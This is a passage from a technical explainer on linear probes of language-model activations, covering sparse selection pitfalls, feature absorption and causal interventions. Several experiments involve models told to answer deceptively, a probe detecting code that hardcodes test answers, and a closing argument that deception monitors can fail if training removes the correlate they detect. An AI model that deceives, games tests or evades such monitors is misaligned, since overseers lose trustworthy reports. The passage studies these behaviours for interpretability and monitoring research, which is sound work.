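Early layers often spread an attribute over a few neurons, each of which also responds to unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect compound words such as "social security". Many seemed to detect them almost perfectly on the probing dataset, but in a larger body of text they also responded to a huge variety of other phrases. The summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because each neuron responded to a different set of other phrases.

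Larger models concentrated attributes in fewer neurons on average, with many exceptions. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to decode from a few neurons as models grew, but this hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words. Some simple attributes of the text were more concentrated in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model may replace one neuron for capital letters with separate neurons for uses such as abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

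A probe that does poorly with one neuron and well with several is hard to interpret. If the probe detects athletes, for example, the model might have several neurons that each respond to many unrelated things, or one neuron for each sport. Checking which neurons are active together can distinguish the two cases, because in the second case an athlete usually activates only one sport's neuron.

The choice of negative examples matters too. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity in the raw text. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to affect the score.

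### Weights that cancel noise

In the cases so far, the selected coordinates at least varied with the attribute. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) warned in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a coordinate can have a large weight without varying with the attribute.

Let s be 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and let n be noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3, unrelated to sentiment. A representation has two coordinates:

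x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

A probe that uses only x₁ is right 63% of the time. One that uses only x₂ is right 50% of the time, because x₂ contains no information about sentiment. But x₁ − x₂ is exactly s, so a probe that gives x₁ and x₂ weights of equal size and opposite sign, with the weight on x₁ positive, is always right.

A feature that contains only noise can get a much larger weight than one that contains the signal. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the general solution. If x₁ = a₁s + d₁n and x₂ = d₂n, where s is the signal and n is the noise, the weights that recover s are 1/a₁ for x₁ and −d₁/(a₁d₂) for x₂. If d₂ is a tenth of d₁, the weight on x₂ must be ten times the weight on x₁ in magnitude.

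Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example, in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need age to correct for the patient's baseline. Something similar could easily happen in a language model. If one neuron responds to both "social security" and an unrelated phrase, a probe for "social security" can do better by giving a negative weight to another neuron that responds only to the unrelated phrase.

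An L1 penalty doesn't reliably exclude such coordinates. With 200 balanced examples, and ignoring sampling error, x₁ gets a non-zero weight once C exceeds 0.01. The class-mean difference of x₂ is zero, so x₂ can't be the first coordinate to get a non-zero weight. But once the probe uses x₁, its predictions are too high whenever n is high. This makes the residuals negatively correlated with x₂, which gets a negative weight at a C of about 0.02. Keeping only the coordinates with large class-mean differences, as Gurnee and colleagues did, would exclude x₂ but limit accuracy to 63%.

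The same problem affects a popular alternative to reading the weights, which is to shuffle a coordinate's values across inputs and measure the loss of accuracy. Shuffling x₂ reduces the probe's accuracy from 100% to 59%, which makes x₂ look very important. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about shuffling in a similar two-coordinate model.

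### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish the weights, which show how to extract a signal from the coordinates, from the *activation pattern*, which shows how each coordinate changes with the signal. For a single probe with score z = w·x, the pattern is

a = Cov(x) w / Var(z)

where Cov(x) is the covariance matrix of the coordinates. Entry aⱼ is the covariance of coordinate j with the score, divided by the variance of the score. In the example, the variances of x₁ and x₂ are 10 and 9, and their covariance is 9. With weights (1, −1), the score is s, which has a variance of 1, and

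a₁ = 10 × 1 + 9 × (−1) = 1

a₂ = 9 × 1 + 9 × (−1) = 0

The pattern correctly assigns nothing to x₂. With `Z` and `model` defined as in the convergence check, the calculation takes two lines:

```python
z = model.decision_function(Z)
pattern = (Z - Z.mean(axis=0)).T @ (z - z.mean()) / (len(z) * z.var())
```

The pattern is closely related to the class-mean difference. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that for linear discriminant analysis, another linear classifier, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix gives exactly the class-mean difference. A researcher who only wants to know which coordinates vary with the attribute can therefore compute that difference without training a probe. The pattern is more useful for examining what a particular probe responds to. For instance, if a gender probe mostly responds to occupation,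 its pattern will be large on coordinates that vary with occupation.

The conversion also loses information about which coordinates a probe uses, so one still has to look at the weights to find them. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) notes that the pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions. Two probes that use entirely different coordinates but give every input the same score therefore have the same pattern. A coordinate with a weight of exactly zero can also have a large entry in the pattern.

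### Why a zero weight doesn't show absence

Suppose two coordinates contain the same sentiment signal with slightly different errors, so that their correlation is 0.99. An L1 probe often puts all the weight on whichever coordinate has a slightly larger class-mean difference in the training sample. If the probe is refitted on a new sample, the weight may well go to the other one.

A coordinate with zero weight can predict sentiment about as well as a selected one. Removing the selected coordinates and refitting the probe can reveal this. If accuracy barely falls, other coordinates contain much the same information, and repeating the process shows roughly how many do. Gurnee and colleagues recommend this kind of iterative pruning because a search for the sparsest classifier can miss important neurons that are redundant in the dataset.

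One experiment suggests that neurons may be more redundant in larger models. Setting a single French-language neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest Pythia model, but by only 0.2% in the largest. The largest model has about 40 times as many neurons, and others may have served the same function.

### When L1 selection finds the right set

There is a large literature on when an L1 penalty recovers the "true set", meaning the coordinates that still help to predict the attribute when all the others are known. Roughly, the following have to hold:

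- The true set is small compared with the number of training examples.
- Each coordinate in it has a large enough effect to stand out from sampling noise.
- No coordinate in it is nearly a weighted sum of the others in the set.
- No coordinate outside it is too easy to predict from those inside. Statisticians call the precise version the irrepresentable condition.
- The penalty is strong enough to exclude the irrelevant coordinates and weak enough to keep the relevant ones.

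The fourth condition is the least intuitive. Suppose the label depends on x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with unit variance, and a third coordinate is

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e

where e is independent noise, also with unit variance. The probe doesn't need x₃. But 1.5x₃ equals x₁ + x₂ plus a little noise, and it has a penalty of 1.5 instead of 2. The class-mean difference of x₃ is also a third larger than that of x₁ or x₂, so x₃ enters first. Collecting more data doesn't reliably remove it.

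These conditions are hard to check for a real representation because checking them requires knowing the true set. They are also unlikely to hold when thousands of coordinates are strongly correlated. Even perfect recovery wouldn't solve the noise problem, because x₂ in that example improves the prediction when x₁ is known and therefore belongs to the true set.

### Changing the penalty changes the list

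Tiwari, Davis and colleagues give a recent example of how unstable the top weights can be in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). They mainly studied which features affect a model's answers, but they also examined a logistic regression probe trained on Gemma 2 9B when the model had been told to answer factual questions deceptively. At each of three penalty strengths, they compared the 30 features with the largest weights to the top 30 from an unpenalised probe. They report the overlap as a Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either.

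| C | Jaccard index | Features in both lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 23 of 30 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 18 of 30 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 4 of 30 |

Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% throughout, so it could not be used to detect that the list had changed almost completely. The paper doesn't specify the penalty. It may have been L2, scikit-learn's default, so these figures can't be taken as a measure of the instability of L1 selection.

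The unpenalised probe is also a questionable standard, because if a hyperplane separates the training data, the probe's weights depend on when the solver stops. Tiwari and colleagues concluded that "the features the probe relies on" isn't well defined without an arbitrary choice of penalty, and instead used a truth direction that doesn't require one. That makes the ranking reproducible, but it can still put the wrong features at the top.

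### Elastic net and stability selection

The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie proposed in 2005, combines the two penalties:

C Σᵢ ℓᵢ + r Σⱼ |wⱼ| + ½(1 − r) Σⱼ wⱼ²

Here r is between 0 and 1 (`l1_ratio` in scikit-learn). Suppose the probe needs a total weight of 1 on two identical coordinates. The L1 part is the same however this weight is divided between them, but the sum of squares is 1 if all the weight is on one coordinate and 0.5 if it is split equally. The elastic net therefore gives identical coordinates equal weights and tends to keep or drop strongly correlated coordinates together.

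In a method they call adaptive thresholding, Gurnee and colleagues fitted an elastic-net probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, fitted a new probe to those, and repeated this with fewer neurons each time. An elastic net usually gives non-zero weights to more neurons than a pure L1 probe does, and the researcher has to choose r as well as C.

Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, measures how much the list depends on the sample:

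1. Draw a random half of the training data.
2. Fit an L1-penalised probe and record which weights are non-zero.
3. Repeat this, for example 100 times.
4. Keep the coordinates that the probe selected in at least a share t of the runs, such as 90%.

Doubling C keeps the penalty per example the same as for the full dataset. Related examples, such as reviews of one film, should stay together.

The method comes with a bound on false selections. If each run selects q of the d coordinates on average, and t is above one half, the expected number of irrelevant coordinates on the final list is at most

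q² / ((2t − 1)d)

With 4,096 coordinates, an average of 20 selected per run and a threshold of 90%, the upper bound on the expected number of irrelevant coordinates that stability selection keeps is about 0.12. The proof assumes that every irrelevant coordinate is equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful for correlated activations.

Near-duplicate coordinates can both be missing from the final list. If the probe selects one of two copies in half of the runs and the other copy in the rest, neither reaches the required 90%. One remedy is to group strongly correlated coordinates beforehand and count a group as selected whenever the probe selects any of its members.

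Neither remedy removes noise-cancelling coordinates. If x₂ improves the prediction in every sample, stability selection will keep it every time.

### Feature absorption

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent whose description seems obvious can also mislead a researcher. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how SAEs for Gemma 2 2B represent the first letter of a word. They fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression probe to all the latents, kept the k latents with the largest weights, and fitted an ordinary probe to those, for each k from 1 to 15.

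One latent appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short", even though the model could spell "short" and a probe on the raw activations identified its first letter. A separate latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its cosine similarity with the "starts with S" probe was only about a fifth of the first latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of the S direction to the representation.

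Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption* and trace it to the SAE's training, which rewards using few latents at once. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can activate one latent instead of two by adding the S direction to the "short" latent and leaving the general S latent off. In an artificial dataset with four known features, an SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature could only occur together with another. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

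Absorption can make an L1 probe's non-zero weights misleading because the absorbing latents are rarely active. Suppose the main latent has a value of 1 on 70% of S-words, the "short" latent has a value of 5 on one S-word in 500, and both are zero otherwise. Their class-mean differences are 0.7 and 0.01. With balanced classes, standardising the latents still leaves differences of about 1.5 and 0.06. Any penalty strong enough to select only a few latents will exclude the "short" latent. The researcher may then wrongly conclude that the selected latent means "starts with S" and that the "short" latent is unrelated to spelling.

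A weaker penalty may give some of the absorbing latents non-zero weights, but the list then becomes long and full of latents for individual words. It's more informative to examine the positive examples that the sparse probe misses but a dense probe on the raw activations gets right. If the same specific latents are active on those examples, absorption is a likely explanation.

Absorption differs from *feature splitting*, where an SAE divides an attribute into recognisable parts. In one SAE, separate latents responded to words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". Adding the second latent to a k-sparse probe sharply increased the F1 for that letter, which makes this kind of split easy to detect. Absorption into hundreds of single-word latents is harder to notice, because each extra latent improves the score only slightly.

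### Predicting the representation from attributes

All of these probes predict an attribute from a representation. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) do the reverse. Their *encoding probe*, a linear regression with an L2 penalty, predicts the activations from a set of attributes. They measure the share of the activations' variance that the probe leaves unexplained, then remove one group of attributes and refit the probe. The increase in unexplained variance is that group's contribution beyond what the remaining attributes can explain.

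With one binary attribute and no penalty, an encoding probe's coefficients are the class-mean differences, so x₂ gets a coefficient of zero in the noise example. The probe is more informative than class-mean differences when attributes are correlated. In a dataset where most nurses are women, a coordinate that depends only on occupation also has a class-mean difference for gender. An encoding probe given both attributes can assign that difference to occupation, as long as the data includes enough male nurses or female engineers to tell the two apart.

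Shen and colleagues applied the encoding probe to wav2vec 2.0, a speech model with 12 layers. An ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Although the speaker was easier to decode, removing the speaker labels from the encoding probe increased the unexplained variance less than removing the phonetic attributes did. In a version of the model trained further to identify speakers, removing the speaker labels had the larger effect in the upper layers. Phonetic attributes contributed almost nothing there, although an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds more accurately than guessing from class frequencies would.

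They also tested whether probes for syntax succeed only because words tend to have particular grammatical roles. In BERT and in two versions of the speech model, removing the syntactic attributes increased the unexplained variance even when the encoding probe still had a vector for each word's meaning. Syntax therefore explained some variance that the word vectors didn't, though it contributed less than the words did.

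An encoding probe can only control for attributes the researcher includes, and its results depend on how the researcher describes them. A group of attributes with more dimensions can explain more variance just because it is more detailed, so Shen and colleagues advise caution in ranking groups. They found, for example, that a list of probabilities for every possible speech sound explained more variance than the single most likely sound. An attribute with a small contribution may still be important to the model, which may depend heavily on a direction that accounts for very little of the variance.

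## Does the model use what the probe decodes?

A model can contain information that has no effect on its output, and a probe may decode it as easily as information the model uses, so telling the two apart requires an intervention.

### How information can be decodable but unused

Because layers only add to the residual stream, information from the input stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Training does little to remove information that does no harm.

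Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021). They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data where a property such as verb tense didn't help with the task. Probes still predicted the property better than chance, largely because the pretrained word embeddings already contained it. A good probe score therefore didn't show that the training task required the property.

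Unneeded information can even reach the output. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. They then trained linear probes to predict things the question hadn't mentioned, such as whether a photograph contained a person. Some of these probes used only the final logits, the model's scores for possible next tokens. The results below are for Qwen3-VL-8B.

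| What the probe sees | Balanced accuracy for "contains a person" |
|---|---|
| Hidden state at the best layer | 94% |
| The logits for "Yes" and "No" | 50% |
| Twice as many top logits as the model has layers | 73% |
| Thirteen times as many | 92% |

When the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the scores of the other tokens don't affect what it writes. The probe could still decode from several hundred logits whether the picture contained a person, even though this information could no longer influence the answer. The model may have used the information earlier, for instance because bicycles often appear with people.

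An attribute can also be decodable because it correlates with something the model does use. For example, a probe for gender may rely on occupation. Or the attribute may lie along a direction that later layers don't use. Suppose the model answers "yes" when 2x₁ − x₂ is positive and "no" otherwise. Adding any multiple of (1, 2) to the representation leaves 2x₁ − x₂ unchanged. If inputs with and without an attribute differ only along (1, 2), a probe can separate them perfectly, but the attribute can't affect the answer. If the representation has 4,096 coordinates, a linear choice between two tokens depends on one direction and is unaffected by changes in the 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to it. Earlier in the network, many more components use the representation, so fewer directions are likely to be irrelevant.

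### Erasing, adding and swapping

The toy probe has weights w = (1.5, −0.5). Excluding the intercept, its weighted sum is 1.3 for the representation x = (1.0, 0.4) and −1.3 for a second input's representation, x′ = (−0.6, 0.8). The three common interventions change x as follows.

| Intervention | Formula | Result | New weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase | x − (w·x / w·w)w | (0.22, 0.66) | 0 |
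| Add, with α = −2 | x + αw/‖w‖ | (−0.90, 1.03) | −1.86 |
| Swap | x + ((w·x′ − w·x) / w·w)w | (−0.56, 0.92) | −1.3 |

The model then continues from the changed representation. If erasing the attribute makes the output worse, the output depended on something the erasure removed. If adding the direction changes the output, later layers respond to it. Swapping tests a more specific prediction, that the output should change to the one that fits the second input.

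### Erasing: amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) introduced the erasure test in *Amnesic Probing*. A careful version has these steps:

1. Measure the model's performance on the task of interest, such as predicting a missing word.
2. Erase the attribute at one layer, for example by iterative nullspace projection, and check that newly trained linear probes now score at chance.
3. Run the rest of the model on the changed representations and measure its performance again.
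4. Repeat the third step after removing the same number of random directions instead.

The fourth step is necessary because erasing an attribute with many values can remove many directions, which would probably do some damage whatever they encoded. Only damage beyond that is evidence that the model uses the attribute. Tiwari and colleagues summarise the findings as showing that a probe's performance need not correlate with how important the attribute is for the task.

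If performance doesn't change, the model may still be using a nonlinear version of the attribute, which the projection leaves in place.

### Adding the probe's direction

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, gave language models short stories in which something goes wrong and asked them to rate a character's responsibility or blame as "no", "low", "medium" or "high". They trained L2-penalised logistic regression probes on five of the models for five attributes of the character's situation, including whether the character acted intentionally and whether the character was obliged to prevent the harm.

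They subtracted from each probe's weight vector most of the part that the other probes' weights could explain. Without this step, pushing the representation along "intention" could also push it along "obligation". They then either added the remaining direction to the representation from which the model predicts its answer or subtracted it.

To pass the test, adding the direction had to raise the rating and subtracting it had to lower the rating in significantly more than half of the test questions. A rating already at one end of the scale only had to move the other way. The change also had to be larger than the change from a random direction of the same length and the change from a direction taken from a probe trained on shuffled labels.

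With five models, five attributes and two kinds of judgment, there were 50 combinations at each depth.

| Position in the network | Combinations that passed |
|---|---|
| 20% of the way through | 6 |
| 60% | 33 |
| Final layer | 9 |

The attributes were still easy to decode near the output, so the drop at the final layer is a good example of information that remains decodable after it has mostly stopped affecting the model's answers. But the 41 failures at that layer don't show that the directions had no effect, because a direction that changes 40% of the answers would fail this test.

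Intention and obligation passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, at 60% and 80% depth. They were also the easiest attributes to decode, so for these two at least, a high probe score was a good guide to where an intervention would work.

Adding a direction can't show that the model normally relies on it. The added vector may be larger than any difference between real inputs, and a large enough vector would change the output somehow along many directions. The random direction therefore has to have the same length.

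### Swapping in the value from another input

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether replacing part of a model's representation changes one attribute without changing others. Suppose a researcher has found a part that seems to encode a city's continent. They run Llama 2 7B on "Paris is in the continent of", but replace this part with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. If the part encodes the continent, the model should answer "Asia". The researcher then makes the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the model should still answer "French".

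The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes to the other input's value. The Iso (isolation) score is the share in which other attributes stay the same. Huang and colleagues average the two and report results for cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

Two of the methods compared use an L1-penalised linear classifier to select features. One describes the representation by its principal components, and the other by the 16,384 latents of an SAE. The classifier learns to predict the attribute from these coordinates, and the swap replaces every coordinate whose weight exceeds a small threshold. A third method finds a set of directions whose removal makes a linear classifier fail. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to swap by checking whether the model's output changes correctly, without training a classifier for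 the attribute. Its multi-task version also learns to leave other attributes unchanged.

| What the swap replaces | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole representation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components chosen by an L1 classifier | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE latents chosen by an L1 classifier | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions from an adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
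| Directions from DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Directions from multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A score near 50 is about what swapping nothing would achieve. Llama answered about 95% of these prompts correctly without any intervention, which would give an Iso score of about 95, a Cause score near zero and an average of about 48. The latents that the L1 classifier selected did no better than this on average. They may have changed the target attribute in many cases, but if so, they changed other attributes nearly as often.

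The poor results have causes other than the L1 penalty. An SAE reconstructs the representation imperfectly, so passing the representation through it causes some damage regardless of which latents the researcher swaps. With principal components, the classifier mostly selected the first few, whatever the penalty strength. We'd expect this if the component values weren't standardised, because the first components vary the most and the L1 penalty favours coordinates with larger scales.

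Linear probes predicted every attribute with 99% or 100% accuracy when the test used new prompts about entities from the probes' training data. A probe can do this by learning which attributes go with each city, even if the model has no separate direction for each attribute. On new entities, the probes' accuracy was 96% for a city's continent but only 18% for its latitude.

Some attributes may be inseparable in the model. Every supervised method did poorly at changing a city's country without also changing its language, or its latitude without its longitude. If a swap moves Paris to Japan, its continent should change too, so a perfect Iso score isn't always desirable.

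### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer?

A probe's direction can affect the output even if the features with the largest weights have little effect. For example, Tiwari and colleagues used a truth direction as their main probe, and it separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. Removing it at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which they had told to answer deceptively, changed 18.1% of the model's "True" or "False" answers, so the model did use some information along that direction.

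They then looked for the SAE latents responsible. If latent i has activation fᵢ and adds the direction dᵢ to the representation, the probe's score is approximately

w·x ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

One ranking used the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how well a latent's direction aligns with the probe. Another used the gradient of the difference between the "True" and "False" logits, which measures how much a small change in the latent would affect the answer. A third method trained a mask with an L1 penalty to reproduce the probe's score from as few latents as possible. Unlike the alignment ranking, the mask depends on how active each latent is.

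In each case, they removed 16 latents by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the representation.

| How they chose the 16 latents | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both alignment and gradient | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment only | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient only | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Only 22 latents were in the top 200 for both alignment and gradient, compared with about two expected by chance. Alignment was a poor guide because a latent can point in exactly the probe's direction but almost never be active.

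The title "Decodability is Not Causality" overstates these results. Removing the latents that contributed most to the probe's score on real inputs also changed the most answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction. Ranking latents by weight alone was the unreliable step, so anyone using an L1-penalised probe on SAE latents should also look at each weight multiplied by the latent's typical activation.

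The ordering held across five random seeds. But the gap between latents high on both rankings and latents important only to the probe shrank when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Removing the first set then changed 12.2% of answers, and removing the second changed 8.5%. Removing more latents didn't always change more answers. For latents high on both rankings, the share of changed answers peaked at 31% with 96 removed and fell to 10% with 126 removed, because the lower-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way.

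Removing latents also did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Part of this imbalance arises because the model originally answered "True" 710 times, but 12% of the original "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of the "False" ones.

In a second experiment, a probe on Qwen3-8B detected code that passes visible tests by hardcoding their answers. The experiment failed because the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing 50 latents changed 33% of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but 2% on the actual representation. Researchers should make this comparison before they interpret any intervention on SAE latents.

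### Tracing a probe's score through the network

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) asked which earlier computations produce a probe's score. They replaced each feed-forward layer with transcoder features, which are sparse features trained to reproduce the layer's output, so that they could trace how much each feature contributes to a later quantity. That quantity is usually the logit of the next token, but they also traced the score of a linear probe and compared the features that contribute to each.

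They then removed features that appeared in only one of the two traces, or in both. These are the results for two probes on Gemma 2 2B.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's trace | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
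| In both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Removing 60% of the toxicity probe's score never changed the next token, and changing the token barely affected the score. This makes sense for a prompt that quotes an abusive message and continues with "The platform", where the next word might be "removed" whether or not the model represents how abusive the message is.

Palit and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that "knowing and saying" depend on separate circuits. The features that appear in both traces had the largest effect on both probe scores and often changed the next token too. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, removing the features found only in the truthfulness probe's trace had almost no effect on the probe's score. The next token is also a narrow measure of use. Information about toxicity could leave the next token unchanged and still affect what the model writes two sentences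 later.

The traces are perhaps most useful for finding out what a probe responds to. Much of the toxicity score came from two features in the first layer, one active on insults about a person's intelligence and the other on expletives and slurs. A researcher who saw this would want to test the probe on toxic messages that contain neither. The most informative feature for the sentiment probe was active in 87 of 100 cases, but about equally for positive and negative prompts, so it probably detected that the text was a film review.

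Probes were also more accurate at layers where fewer features accounted for most of the influence on the score. A model given only the structure of the traces predicted the probes' accuracy with a rank correlation of 0.91, although the pattern was weaker in Llama.

### Directions that steer without being decodable

Conversely, steering can work where decoding fails. Nadaf added function vectors to Llama 3.1 8B to make it name the capitals of countries. With the best settings, adding a vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy. But when Nadaf applied the logit lens to the unsteered model, the correct capital was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer. Nadaf's version of the tuned lens did no better.

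This makes sense if the vector specifies the operation and not the answer. An instruction to name the capital would be the same for France and Japan, and the remaining 28 layers could compute which city that is. Consistent with this, the function vectors mostly decoded to unrelated tokens when passed through the unembedding.

The gap is suspiciously large, however. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual next-token scores. After steering, it found the correct capital in at most 7.8% of cases, although the model named it in up to 88%. A likely reason is that Nadaf counted a response as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in five generated tokens, but scored the lens on a particular token at a single position. This difference in scoring may explain part of the apparent failure to decode the answer.

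The results also differed between models. In the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, adding the vector for object colours raised the lens's success rate from 1% to 92%, so there the intervention did produce a readable answer. In either case, a direction can change the output even if the answer wasn't already readable along it, so a failed probe doesn't rule out steering.

### What can go wrong with an intervention

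**Collateral damage** is the most familiar problem. Removing a direction removes everything that varies along it, including attributes the researcher never considered. In RAVEL, swapping the continent feature that DAS found also changed the model's answer about the time zone 62% of the time. Some of those changes are legitimate, since time zone names such as "Asia/Shanghai" contain the continent. Canby and colleagues argue that an intervention should remove all of the target attribute (completeness) and leave unrelated information alone (selectivity). Comparing against random directions shows whether any change of that size would do the same damage, but testing selectivity requires measuring other attributes, as the Iso score does.

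It also helps to check whether the output still makes sense. Tiwari and colleagues found that the share of answers that were "True" or "False" stayed at 100%, and they measured how far the whole next-token distribution had moved.

**Unnatural activations** are harder to rule out. Huang and colleagues point out that most possible interventions set the representation to a value that no input produces. The model's response to such a value may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Swaps reduce the problem because the new value comes from a real input, but they can still create combinations of values that never occur.

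A two-coordinate example shows how this can mislead. Suppose the second coordinate is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but later layers depend only on the first coordinate, which is always 0 on real inputs. Swapping the values of a positive review at (0, 1) and a negative one at (0, −1) along the direction (1, 1) moves the positive review to (−1, 0). The output may change because the first coordinate is no longer 0, even though the model uses neither coordinate to judge real reviews.

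Nadaf cites work by Makelov and others on such "dormant pathways". A method such as DAS, which searches for directions that change the output, could find one. An L1-penalised probe would give the first coordinate a weight of zero, since that coordinate never varies, and swapping along the probe's direction would correctly have no effect. Pathways of this kind may account for some of the advantage when a direction trained to change the output does much better than a probe's direction, as Tigges and colleagues found for sentiment.

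**Compensation** can hide a model's use of an attribute. If two coordinates hold copies of the same attribute and either is enough, removing one leaves the output unchanged, as may have happened with the French-language neuron in the largest Pythia model. Attention can also bring an attribute back from other tokens after a researcher erases it from one. New probes trained on later-layer representations computed after the erasure would show whether the attribute has returned. If it has, an unchanged output is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

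A positive result from a well-controlled swap is much stronger evidence than a negative result from an erasure. A successful swap produces the particular new output that was predicted, which random damage would rarely do. If the output doesn't change after an erasure, there are several ordinary explanations other than the model not using the information.

### When prediction is enough

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses what the probe decodes. A misuse monitor has to detect dangerous requests reliably, and it matters less whether the model's next word depends on the direction the probe uses. In the quoted-abuse example, a toxicity probe may be useful because the model's reply gives no sign of the abuse.

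Privacy audits also don't depend on whether the model needed the information, because logits that reveal what is in a user's photograph expose it either way. Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated an attacker who sees only the top 20 logits, the number that some commercial interfaces expose. On images of simple shapes, probes on Qwen's logits predicted the relevant object's colour 48% of the time, compared with 12% by chance, though in some cases the question put to the model had mentioned the colour. On two of the tasks, as few as 100 queries were enough to beat chance.

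The monitoring argument depends on the probe staying reliable. If a deception probe detects a correlate that plays no part in producing the deception, further training could remove the correlate and leave the deception intact. This should be less likely if the probe detects something the model relies on to deceive, though the model might still switch to a different mechanism. Interventions are therefore worth some effort even when only prediction matters, and so is retesting the probe after every change to the model.

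Probes also reduce the number of causal experiments a researcher needs to run. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per token allows far too many interventions to try them all. A researcher can fit probes at every layer in minutes, then run the slower causal experiments on only a few promising layers and directions. A sparse probe narrows the search further, to particular coordinates. Yu and colleagues' results for intention and obligation suggest that this can work well, but their results at the final layer show why a researcher shouldn't choose a layer by probe score alone.
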